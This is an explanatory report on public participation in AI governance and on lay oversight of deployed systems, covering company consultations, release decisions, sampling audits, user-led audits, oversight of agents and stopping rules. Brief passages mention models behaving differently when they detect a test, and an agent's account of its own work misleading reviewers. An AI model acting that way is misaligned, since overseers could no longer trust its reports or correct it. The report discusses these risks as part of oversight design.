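Meta has instead worked with Stanford on deliberative polls that it calls community forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the October 2023 forum on generative AI. In October 2024, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's April 2025 analysis, participants discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. A recurring theme in the forums, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI*, was that people were open to various uses of chatbots as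 long as they were properly informed. Meta says that its teams use the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", which does not commit it to changing anything.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names members of staff as its lead authors, thanks external reviewers, and calls the current text "the final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. In March, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page announced the results of a study in which nearly 81,000 people described their hopes and fears about AI. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, and the study did not ask them to approve a constitution.

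### Who decides whether to release a model

The companies mostly asked participants how a model should behave once people were using it, and did not ask them to decide whether to train or release a more capable one.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said that AI was moving too fast. In May 2026, California opened an online consultation on AI to all its residents. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted companies to "open up their black box", according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). Because anyone could join, the participants may not have resembled the state's population as closely as a sampled panel would.

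At the main laboratories, executives and internal committees decide whether to release models, under policies the companies write themselves. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public does not choose the trust's members, who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) includes their commentary.

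Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who decide on releases, though a board committee can delay them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves approval to a corporate governance body, and Meta's 2025 framework leaves it to senior decision-makers. None of these policies gives users or a public panel a vote. Governments can still restrict releases by law, which gives voters an indirect say.

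### Outside assessors and a limit on capability

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access to their systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

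These assessors are technical experts who can investigate matters that a citizens' jury could not, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. But they do not represent the public or decide on releases.

Landemore and Tang (2026) further object, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, that if laboratories hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, the results will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that reflects the world's diversity and is independent of laboratories and governments to help set the pace of frontier AI development. Such an assembly would still need technical evidence from assessors, and companies or governments would have to agree to act on its conclusions.

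On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that the suggested measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

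Many lay people could follow that definition, but few could judge how much more dangerous a model becomes when its perplexity falls from 4 to 3.8. Experts disagree about the measure. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A public panel would be better placed to help with the safeguards, by deciding which harms they must prevent and how much risk is acceptable.

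### Legitimacy and power

Critics charge that public consultations lend a company legitimacy without giving anyone outside it power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, makes the related argument that Claude's 2026 constitution leaves Anthropic to decide, and is so thorough that it seems to settle matters the public should still be debating. A consultation could add to that impression, because the company could cite a thousand participants in support of a text it controls.

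Organisers reply that they do use what people tell them. Before Meta published the results of its 2023 forum, its head of governance insights told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to use such input but that "the commitment is very real". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the project's public dialogues to test assumptions and shape their evaluations. A company also has a reason to keep the final decision, since it may be liable for harm its product causes, while the participants are not.

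Outsiders can look for several signs that a consultation can influence a company's decisions. Before seeing the results, the company could promise to adopt the recommendations or publish its reasons for rejecting them by a fixed date. OpenAI published decisions that went against some of its participants' wishes, and a prior promise would make it harder for any company to report only the convenient answers. Other signs are who writes the questions, who chooses the experts, and whether participants can recommend that the company not release a model. After making a change, the company could show participants the new wording and test whether the model follows it.

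The strongest sign of a panel's influence would be a company making a major sacrifice at its request, such as postponing a launch or dropping a profitable feature. A clarification about political content and a principle on disability rights are real changes, but OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt them without giving up much.

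## Oversight by non-experts after a system is in use

People who had no say in choosing a system are often the first to see it go wrong. Suppose the housing office has bought its software for ranking repairs, and a coordinator notices a burst pipe listed below a dripping tap. She can send a plumber to the burst pipe, but to prevent the same mistake next week, her report has to reach someone who can change the model, probably at the vendor. She tells her manager, who tells whoever runs the contract, who then has to get the vendor to act, and any of them may treat the pipe as a one-off.

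### Overrides by frontline staff

Staff override a system when they depart from its recommendation. A technical fault in Allegheny County's Family Screening Tool created an unusual chance to study overrides. The tool gives calls to the child welfare hotline a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation. For a time, the fault made some database queries return zeros, which made some scores wrong.

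Although the errors were often small, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had information from the call that the score did not reflect. *Better Together?* (2025), one of the first randomised trials of such a tool in child protection, also describes social workers who knew exactly which information the algorithm used and which only they had.

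The fault in Allegheny County came to light only some time after launch. An override corrects one case, and a supervisor who approves 30 overrides in a month may see them as 30 separate judgements. If workers gave a one-line reason for each override, someone reading the reasons together might notice that many mentioned missing family history and ask a technician to check the database.

Many problems are never reported. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) describes how frontline workers in automated services anticipate and smooth over clashes between what the system decides and what customers expect. Others often don't see this work. When the repair coordinator is good at quietly fixing the list, her manager has less reason to think anything is wrong with it.

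Reports that get through may still arrive too late. *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (2025), which concerns tools for preventing drug overdoses, notes that researchers often study frontline workers' experiences after a system has been in use for some time, when the structural changes they suggest are hard to make.

### Complaints and appeals

Affected people can complain that something seems wrong or appeal against a particular decision, but first they need to know that a system played a part. The DWP does not tell its reviewers which referrals came from the model, so neither reviewers nor claimants can trace a bad referral back to it.

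European law gives some people ways to question or challenge the use of AI systems. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in it. Article 85 lets people complain to a regulator if they think an organisation has broken the Act. For many fully automated decisions, data protection law also gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

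A successful appeal can leave the fault that caused the decision uncorrected. The official who hears the appeal can usually reverse the decision but cannot change the model. The office pays the claimant and closes her file, while the wrong record or badly chosen threshold continues to affect other people. To prevent this, the office could record the cause of each successful appeal and require the team that runs the system to reply in writing.

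Counting complaints is a poor way to measure errors. Suppose the repair software wrongly delays 200 requests in the north of the city and 50 in the south. If 10 per cent of the affected northern tenants complain and 60 per cent of the southern ones do, the office receives 20 complaints from the north and 30 from the south. It would then send its investigators to the south, where there were fewer errors. Tenants may stay silent because they don't know how long others waited, find the form hard to read, or fear annoying their landlord. Nobody complains about an error in their favour, such as a plumber coming the same day for a dripping tap.

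### Checking a random sample

A random sample includes people who would never complain. Suppose coordinators and tenants check 150 repair requests, chosen at random from all those the software ranked, and find no errors. If the true error rate were 2 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 150 requests would be 0.98^150, or a little under 5 per cent. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 2 per cent.

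This assumes that they recognise every error they see. If they miss some, a simple approximation gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (cases checked × share of errors recognised)

Reviewers who recognise only half the errors can rule out an error rate above 4 per cent after finding no errors in 150 cases. To rule out a rate above 2 per cent, they need about 300 such cases.

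The office can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch by planting known ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend such tests, which they call canaries, as direct evidence of how well someone is reviewing. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 per cent. At 27 per cent, they would need about 550 clean cases. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, which is easier if a coordinator helps to write them.

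A larger sample doesn't help with errors that reviewers cannot recognise. If a tenant reported "a funny smell" and the file doesn't say that the plumber found a gas leak, the reviewers may all agree that a low ranking was right. To catch the error, they would need the plumber's notes or a call to the tenant.

A clean sample for the whole city also does not guarantee much for a small group. If a tenth of the requests come from tenants who write in another language, a sample of 150 will contain about 15 of theirs. Even if all 15 are clean, the error rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 18 per cent. The office could draw a separate, larger sample from that group.

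Complaints are still useful for finding rare but serious errors. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has only about a 14 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 150, but a tenant whose ceiling has fallen in will probably complain. The office should investigate each serious complaint and use the random sample to estimate how common errors are.

### What users find when they run audits

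Users can also investigate a system together without an invitation from the organisation. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) describes a case in which a student posted photographs on Twitter to illustrate a fault in another product, and Twitter's own software kept cropping the previews to show the white faces. The company had already run an internal audit for bias.

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) called this kind of investigation by ordinary users "everyday algorithm auditing". They argued that users can find faults that formal audits miss, however little they know about the algorithm. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), some of these audits have led large technology companies to change or stop using an algorithm. But their success depends heavily on public attention. Anyone can repeat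 a test with photographs, whereas a benefit claimant would have to publish her private records and would still have nothing to compare them with.

Researchers then built tools to make such audits more systematic. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) tested one, IndieLabel, with 17 non-technical people, who examined a popular model that rates how toxic online comments are. Each person labelled a few comments. The tool predicted how that person would label the rest and highlighted topics where the model's ratings seemed to differ from theirs. Participants found problems that formal audits had already identified. They also found under-reported ones, such as the model missing veiled hate and wrongly flagging slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed.

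Some faults are invisible to any single user, however experienced. Uber introduced "dynamic" pricing in London in early 2023, which meant that drivers' pay no longer rose and fell with passengers' fares. The app doesn't show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), 258 British drivers used their legal right to obtain their own data and pooled records of more than 1.5 million trips.

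The researchers spent two years on the project, working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. In one session, 15 drivers helped choose what to measure. One issue was whether working time should include waiting for a job, as an employment tribunal had held, or start only when a driver accepted a trip, as Uber counted it. In the year after the change, Uber's median share of the fare rose, and on some trips its share reached 50 per cent. Most drivers earned less per hour, and they spent more time waiting. No driver could have found this pattern alone. However, the drivers were volunteers, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause.

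The audit also shows that evidence can be published without changing a system. The drivers' evidence reached university researchers through an advocacy group, but Uber had no obligation to alter its pricing once it was published. In *FairFare* (2025), by contrast, American labour organisers used a tool to collect drivers' ride and pay data, and the researchers presented the results in a form that would help the organisers write transparency legislation.

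Newer tools help people test language models. *MonitrLLM* (2026) lets communities collect their own exchanges with these models and record what each person wanted and whether the answer worked for them. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes work with educators in Hawai'i to design auditing tools. It notes that companies often recruit lay auditors through crowdworking platforms, which may not produce the most useful results.

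AI can also help lay auditors, though it makes them somewhat less independent. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students, most with no experience of such work, to find faults in a shopping assistant. Each student spent 12 minutes working without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and the order varied. The AI suggested messages to try, pointed out possible faults and drafted reports. The average success rate rose from 4.0 per cent without AI help to 14.2 per cent with it, but 35 of the students found no faults in either session.

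The students judged their own success, so the AI's opinions may have inflated the improvement. Students submitted 160 reports when an AI draft was available, 150 of them without edits. One student admitted to spending little time thinking about them. The drafts were longer than the students' own reports, and a longer report can look like stronger evidence.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems, and their answers suggest why a valid report may not be acted on. One looked first at the most frequent type of fault, another at the most severe, and a third at privacy, fairness and breaches of policy. A report that fits none of these priorities could go unaddressed for a long time. The professionals also wanted to know how much the auditors had tested, and whether they could replay the exact conversation after the system was repaired. A lay auditor can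 help by saving every message, including those that produced no fault.

Lay auditors tend to overlook some of the people a system could harm. In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 110 non-experts assessed descriptions of 13 public-sector systems. In 81.5 per cent of responses, they named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they named only about half of the expected groups. They usually recognised risks related to race or ethnicity, and often missed those related to age or being a parent. The researchers drew up the list of expected groups themselves, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. Participants read scenarios and did not test live systems, so the study measured which risks people think to look for but not whether they can detect them.

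### When a person has to approve every output

Organisations often promise that a human will approve each output, but people tend to defer to automated advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who saw a risk score anchored their decisions on it. The decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions their racial disparity grew. Experts can defer too. In another study the paper cites, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. But deference doesn't always last. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their earlier practice.

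Allegheny County's call workers may have resisted wrong scores because they had independent evidence. Someone who sees only the score and the records behind it has much less to go on. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers write down their own view before they see the system's output. The housing office could try this with some requests, since doing it for all of them would use up most of the time the software saves.

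Time is often the main limit on oversight. If a coordinator has to approve 300 rankings in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can check only 75. She may do better to check every apparent emergency and a random sample of the rest than to glance at all 300. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores job interviews and may misjudge applicants with poor audio or a different first language. An overseer with many applicants and little time might not notice.

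Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, though the Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

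These duties begin when the Act's high-risk rules take effect. They don't require a qualification in machine learning, so a trained coordinator could be an overseer. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, and Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do what is expected of them. A coordinator who must clear 300 rankings a day has hardly any opportunity to use their authority to disagree.

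### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent is harder to oversee because it acts before anyone sees a final result. Suppose the housing office replaces its ranking software with an agent that reads a tenant's message, looks up the flat, orders a part, books a plumber and closes the request. If a job takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 18 per cent of jobs will contain a mistake. An early mistake, such as the wrong flat number, can make all the later steps wrong too.

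If a coordinator had to approve every step, 200 jobs would require 4,000 approvals. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Technical skill only partly helps, since research they cite found that experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. The agent's account of its work can also be misleading, so reviewers need the log of its actions.

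It is uncertain how well people oversee agents in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies of AI oversight use artificial checking tasks or are only theoretical. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent takes actions, whereas a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, so people may not simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They recommend letting the agent finish a unit of work before showing the whole to a reviewer, but requiring it to stop before any consequential action. The housing office might let the agent look up records freely but require a coordinator's approval before the agent closes a request.

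Public bodies would have to change their routines to oversee AI agents. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), six officials from German federal, state and municipal agencies described how their organisations supervise digital projects. Separate units for matters such as data protection and security had considerable power, including vetoes. Events such as a new project or feature prompted these units to get involved, but they generally did not monitor systems after approval. Some project teams cut back their plans before the units could see them.

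An agent can produce more events in a morning than such a unit reviews in a year. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents must do much of the continuous oversight, with some central control. They want technicians and non-technical staff to design the controls together, in the language of the work, so that a coordinator could see "closed without a visit" instead of an error code. The researchers interviewed only six people, recruited through a course on AI, and asked mainly about existing projects, so the conclusions about agents are partly inference. The officials also said that staff were already overloaded and saw extra oversight duties as a burden, so a department that gives its coordinators an agent to supervise has to take other work away from them.

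### Renewal votes and stopping rules

A periodic vote on renewal brings scattered reports to people who can end a system's use, as when Oakland's council considers the annual reports on its surveillance technology. But a department may reduce a coordinator's 40 notes about wrongly ranked repairs to one sentence in its summary, or leave them out. The vote may also come months after the fault appeared, or too late to give the vendor notice. The department could send those voting the sample results and a list of unanswered reports, and let the staff and tenants who made the reports speak. Continued use should require a vote in favour, so that a postponed meeting doesn't renew the system by default.

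A stopping rule acts sooner. Before launch, the people involved agree on a result that will suspend the system, who will measure it, and what will happen next. Suppose the housing office and its tenants agree to check 150 random requests each month and suspend the software if they find seven or more errors. The chance of a suspension in any month depends on the true error rate and on how many errors the reviewers recognise:

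| True error rate | Reviewers recognise every error | Reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 6% | 80% | 17% |
| 10% | 99% | 63% |

A specialist can calculate the figures in this table, and the tenants and coordinators can decide whether they accept them. If they consider an error rate of 6 per cent intolerable, the rule works well with good reviewers but badly with reviewers who miss half the errors. They could then lower the limit, check more cases or improve the review.

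When the reviewers find a seventh error, the software stops, even if nobody has established why the model is failing, and the vendor has to show that it is safe to restart. The vendor may say, perhaps correctly, that a cold month produced unusual requests. Without the rule, coordinators would have to refute that explanation while the software went on delaying repairs. The AI Act has a looser requirement that an organisation suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the Act gives no figure at which this duty begins.

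Managers will have an incentive to argue that the seventh error doesn't count. The agreement should therefore define an error in advance, with examples, and give disputed cases to someone who doesn't depend on the system's success. The agreement also needs a separate rule for disasters, such as immediate suspension if the software ranks a reported gas leak as routine. The contract has to allow the tenants' representatives to trigger the suspension themselves.

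Stopping use of the software can also do harm if the alternative is worse. The office needs coordinators who can still rank repairs by hand, but people lose skills they don't use. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do their work without AI. Ranking by hand one day a month would keep the coordinators in practice and show the office how many mistakes people currently make without the software.

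## Measured effects of participation

Participation through panels, works councils and monthly checks takes money and staff time. Researchers have measured some of its possible benefits, such as better jobs, higher productivity, wider use of AI and a stronger sense that a system is fair. They have rarely measured whether it leads to better decisions about which systems to use.

The strength of each study depends mainly on what it compares. If researchers choose participants by lottery, a later difference between participants and non-participants probably comes from taking part. A survey may find happier staff at firms that consult them, but those firms may also pay better or have kinder managers, which could explain the difference. A study with no comparison group can show that an outcome is possible, but not that participation caused it.

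### Job quality and productivity

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), an OECD working paper, reports a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council representatives considered a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could affect both the firm's productivity and job quality. Participants used the simulation to explore different design features, then discussed them as a group to reach a common position, according to a summary from Ukraine's national repository of academic texts (НРАТ, *ОЕСР*, 2025).

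The consultations led to agreement on a changed design that both sides considered an improvement. Participants thought it would improve job quality and preserve the firm's productivity gains. These are the judgements of people who negotiated the design and had some reason to think well of their own compromise, not measurements of a factory's output after months of using the system. The firms were also in Germany, where a works council can often delay software that monitors staff, so managers may have been readier to compromise than they would be elsewhere. Milanez calls for research with more participants, sectors and countries to confirm the findings.

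Surveys cover many more workplaces but give weaker evidence of cause. In early 2022, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which sets out the main findings, reports that training and worker consultation were "associated with better outcomes for workers". But consultation may not be the cause, because employers that consult their staff may also train them better and choose gentler tools. Workers who like their employer may also be more likely to remember being consulted and to speak well of the AI.

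The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with over 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers. A larger sample can make the estimate of the association more precise but cannot rule out these other explanations. One of the first publications from the new surveys, the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* (December 2026), found that few firms said AI had played a major role in cutting staff.

"Consultation" can also mean anything from one meeting to months of negotiation. In the OECD's separate survey of managers about algorithmic management, almost two-thirds of firms reported consulting workers or their representatives. The OECD recommends consultation but says more research is needed to measure how well such safeguards work.

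In the German survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 53 per cent of works councils said in 2025 that management always or regularly involved them in introducing new technology, but only 35 per cent said the same about planning it. Most managers (76 per cent) and council members (62 per cent) saw productivity gains from AI. Among managers at companies with such gains, 47 per cent said the company used the gains to make work less intense, and 40 per cent said it used them to save on staff.

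Every company in the survey had a council, so the survey cannot show whether councils led to the gentler uses. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, a news article on the study, reports that employees complained less often of stressful work where management involved the council from the start. However, the researchers interviewed managers and council members, not employees, and their report does not compare work intensity at companies that did and did not involve the council.

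Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong's *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (2026) uses a second German survey, this one of works council members. Many of them said that AI had reduced workloads, but jobs increased slightly overall over two years. Bettina Kohlrausch, director of the institute behind the survey, told Böckler Impuls (2026) that co-determination seemed to be an important factor. She may be right, but this survey, like the first, cannot test that.

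### Use of AI at work

Participation might also affect whether people use AI at all. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which is based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Twelve per cent said they used AI such as ChatGPT at work. The analysis of workers' influence covers 28,007 employees and excludes the self-employed.

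Henseke scored each occupation's exposure by the share of its jobs that involve many tasks a language model could speed up. Computing professionals score high and food preparation assistants score low. To measure employees' say, Henseke averaged their answers to four questions: how often managers consult them before setting objectives, and how often they help improve work processes, influence decisions important to their work, and apply their own ideas.

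As expected, people in exposed occupations used AI more. Henseke then tested whether this link was stronger for employees with more say. In simplified form, the model was:

chance of using AI = *a* × say + *b* × (say × exposure) + other factors

Say and exposure are both measured in standard deviations, which show how far someone is from the average relative to the usual spread. The estimate for *b* was 0.016. If one employee has one standard deviation more say than another in the same occupation, the gap between their chances of using AI is 1.6 percentage points larger in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average than in an average occupation. Allowing for sampling error, the figure could plausibly be between 0.6 and 2.6 points. When Henseke tested employees' say without also testing how education, abstract tasks and similar factors affect the link, the estimate was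 2.5 points.

The link is modest but fairly robust within countries. Across countries, the link between exposure and use was not clearly stronger where employees had more say, although a comparison of 35 countries could easily miss a small effect.

The survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot establish whether having a say came before using AI. Having a say may give people the confidence to try AI. But people who take up AI early may impress their managers and gain influence, or a well-run firm may both listen to its staff and buy them good tools. Henseke compared people in the same occupation and allowed for their education, industry, computer use and other characteristics, which makes some alternative explanations less likely, but no survey can allow for every difference between workplaces.

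In the same paper, Henseke found that the link between AI use and losing tasks to technology mostly reflected the kinds of jobs in which people use AI. Henseke grouped computer users by country and broad type of occupation. A group with 10 percentage points more AI users had about 1.9 points more people reporting that technology had removed tasks. When Henseke allowed for differences between types of occupation, the figure fell to about 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

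The survey questions also covered influence in general, not influence over the choice of AI. Even if influence did increase use, that would not necessarily be a benefit. Employees with a real say might try a poor tool, find that it wastes their time and persuade the firm to drop it, which would count as a failure in a study of uptake.

### Acceptance and perceived fairness

The best evidence that control changes people's attitudes comes from experiments with forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid participants to predict students' test results accurately. Participants could use their own predictions or those of an algorithm they knew was imperfect. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its predictions, and this made their predictions better because the algorithm was more accurate than they were.

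The amount of control hardly mattered. In one study, participants who could change a prediction by up to two percentile points were about as willing to use the algorithm as those who could change it by up to 10. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily a lot. Because the conditions were randomly assigned, the experiments are good evidence that control affected people's willingness to use the algorithm. They are weaker evidence about a benefits office, where staff have to use a system for years and a wrong score can cost someone their income.

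Cheng and Chouldechova repeated part of this work in a 2023 paper with the same main title, but also let some participants choose the training algorithm and others choose which facts about the students it would use. The results mostly confirmed that adjusting predictions makes people more willing to rely on an algorithm. Choosing the training algorithm had a similar effect, but choosing the facts did not. Control over both the design and the predictions worked no better than control over just one of them.

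That result is surprising, because most lay people could say more about which facts matter than about training algorithms. However, the participants were online workers with no connection to the students. A caseworker deciding whether a fraud model should use comments on people's appearance would have relevant knowledge and a reason to care.

A 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley shows that people can value being heard even when it has no effect on the decision. Students worked on a task for which an experimenter set the goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter announced the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest. But those who spoke afterwards, when they could no longer change the goal, still thought it fairer than those who had no chance to speak did.

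Given these findings, organisations should be cautious about judging a consultation by participants' satisfaction. If a housing office let coordinators move each repair up or down the list by one place, they might accept the software more readily, even though a burst pipe ranked near the bottom would stay near the bottom. Tenants might rate a meeting as fair even if the manager had signed the software contract the day before.

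Participants had much more influence in WeBuildAI, a project with the Pittsburgh food charity 412 Food Rescue, whose volunteers take surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation, which can mean choosing between a nearby recipient and a needier one farther away. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped to design an algorithm for making this decision.

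Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty and the time since their last donation. The researchers used these choices to build a model of each person's priorities, and participants could also write their own scoring rules. When a new donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the system adds up the rankings as votes. Suppose there are three recipients, and each model gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. If two models rank them A, B, C and three rank them B, C, A, then B wins with eight points to A's four and C's three. Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count.

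Participants felt that the models represented their views and considered the process fair. The researchers also tested the algorithm on past donations and found that it would have distributed food more equitably than the charity's staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey because it concerns where the food would go. But almost any consistent rule might have spread donations more evenly than a busy dispatcher. The study did not compare the algorithm with one that specialists had designed alone, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from participation.

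Modelling people's priorities saves them from making every decision themselves. A researcher on a social welfare project told Delgado and colleagues that people could not be "constantly voting like 100 times a day" on where resources should go. But a model keeps producing the same votes after the person has changed their mind, unless somebody updates it.

In *Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz*, Lünich, Keller and colleagues asked roughly 2,800 German employees in May 2026 to rate different ways of using AI at work, and found that the ratings did not depend on technical performance alone. The employees were reacting to descriptions, and they may react differently after six months with a real system.

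In *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt*, Krzywdzinski (2024) used the first round of the German works council survey to compare companies by how often management involved the council in introducing technology. Where management regularly involved the council, 24 per cent of managers thought employees' acceptance of AI was low, compared with 38 per cent elsewhere. Among council members, the figures were 36 and 47 per cent. The later report on both rounds instead shows managers as more sceptical than council members in 2024, so one of the publications may have mixed up the two groups. In either case, both groups were less likely to report low acceptance where the council was regularly involved.

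The difference is less clear for high acceptance. Thirty-two per cent of managers who did not regularly involve the council reported high acceptance among employees, slightly more than the 28 per cent of those who did, so the answers of the first group were more divided. Councils that management involved were also much more likely to have enough information, time and outside advice, so involvement itself may not explain the difference. Managers and council members estimated what employees thought of AI, and nobody in this survey asked the employees themselves.

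### Changes to decisions

Few studies measure how participation affects decisions. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 participatory projects and found that participants seldom had much opportunity to change decisions. Sixty-eight projects asked people for their preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of these did so only once. Only three projects involved community members from beginning to end.

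Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners from these projects, and many had wanted to do more. They lacked time and money, or had to satisfy targets set by senior management. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one said, but argued that two hours was better than nothing. Another had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants wanted.

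The review classified how projects involved people, not what happened to the systems afterwards, so it doesn't count the systems that organisations changed, delayed or dropped because of participants. The time a project spent with participants doesn't show whether it acted on what they said, since even a two-hour consultation might have led it to fix a serious fault.

In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's 2025 survey, 40 companies had abandoned an AI application in IT after a pilot, 21 had abandoned one in human resources and 15 in procurement. The researchers suggest that many of these systems had failed to meet inflated expectations, and they do not attribute the decisions to works councils. To measure the councils' effect, they would need to know who had raised the problem with each system and whether companies without an active council would have found it too.

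The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Commissioners in Oakland helped secure bans on some technologies, while six meetings in Allegheny County led to no change that researchers could identify. Kaiser Permanente's agreement is too recent to judge. Anthropic's public constitution experiment was better controlled, but it tested how public input altered a model's behaviour, not whether the public could change a decision to release one.

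A useful count of a panel's effects would include every system the organisation considered, not only those changed or dropped. Twelve systems changed at a panel's request would be impressive out of 15 but much less so out of 300. The organisation would also have to record what the panel asked for, since moving a button and changing a decision threshold would both count as changes. It would then have to check whether the changes helped, because neither dropping nor adopting a system is automatically a success.

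### Why the evidence may be too favourable

Organisations that agree to a study of participation are not typical. A manager who expects a fight with the works council is unlikely to invite researchers to watch. The firms in the OECD experiment and the charity in Pittsburgh let outsiders examine how they made decisions, and might have handled a new system well without formal consultation. Their results may not apply to an employer who consults only because the law requires it.

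Studies that find no effect may also remain unpublished. Suppose 100 organisations test a form of consultation that has no effect. With the usual statistical threshold, two or three of them will find a significant benefit by chance. If only those publish their results, readers will see only successes. Consultants who sell participation and companies that want to appear responsible have little reason to publicise failures. Vendors also have little reason to publicise failed trials of their systems.

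Most of the available studies measure attitudes because they are easier to measure than outcomes. A researcher can ask about fairness at the end of a workshop, but may need a year of records to find out whether tenants get urgent repairs sooner. Attitudes and outcomes can differ. People may like a process that changes nothing, as the students did, or resent a long and difficult negotiation that stops a harmful system.

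Greater acceptance of a system can cause harm if the system makes more errors than the people using it. Suppose coordinators working alone misjudge 10 per cent of repair requests, while the software gets 15 per cent wrong. If the coordinators follow the software in 40 per cent of cases, about 12 per cent of decisions are wrong. If they follow it in 80 per cent of cases after a consultation, the error rate rises to 14 per cent. If the software got only 5 per cent wrong, the same change would reduce errors from 8 to 6 per cent. The office cannot tell whether the consultation has helped or harmed tenants unless it tests the software.

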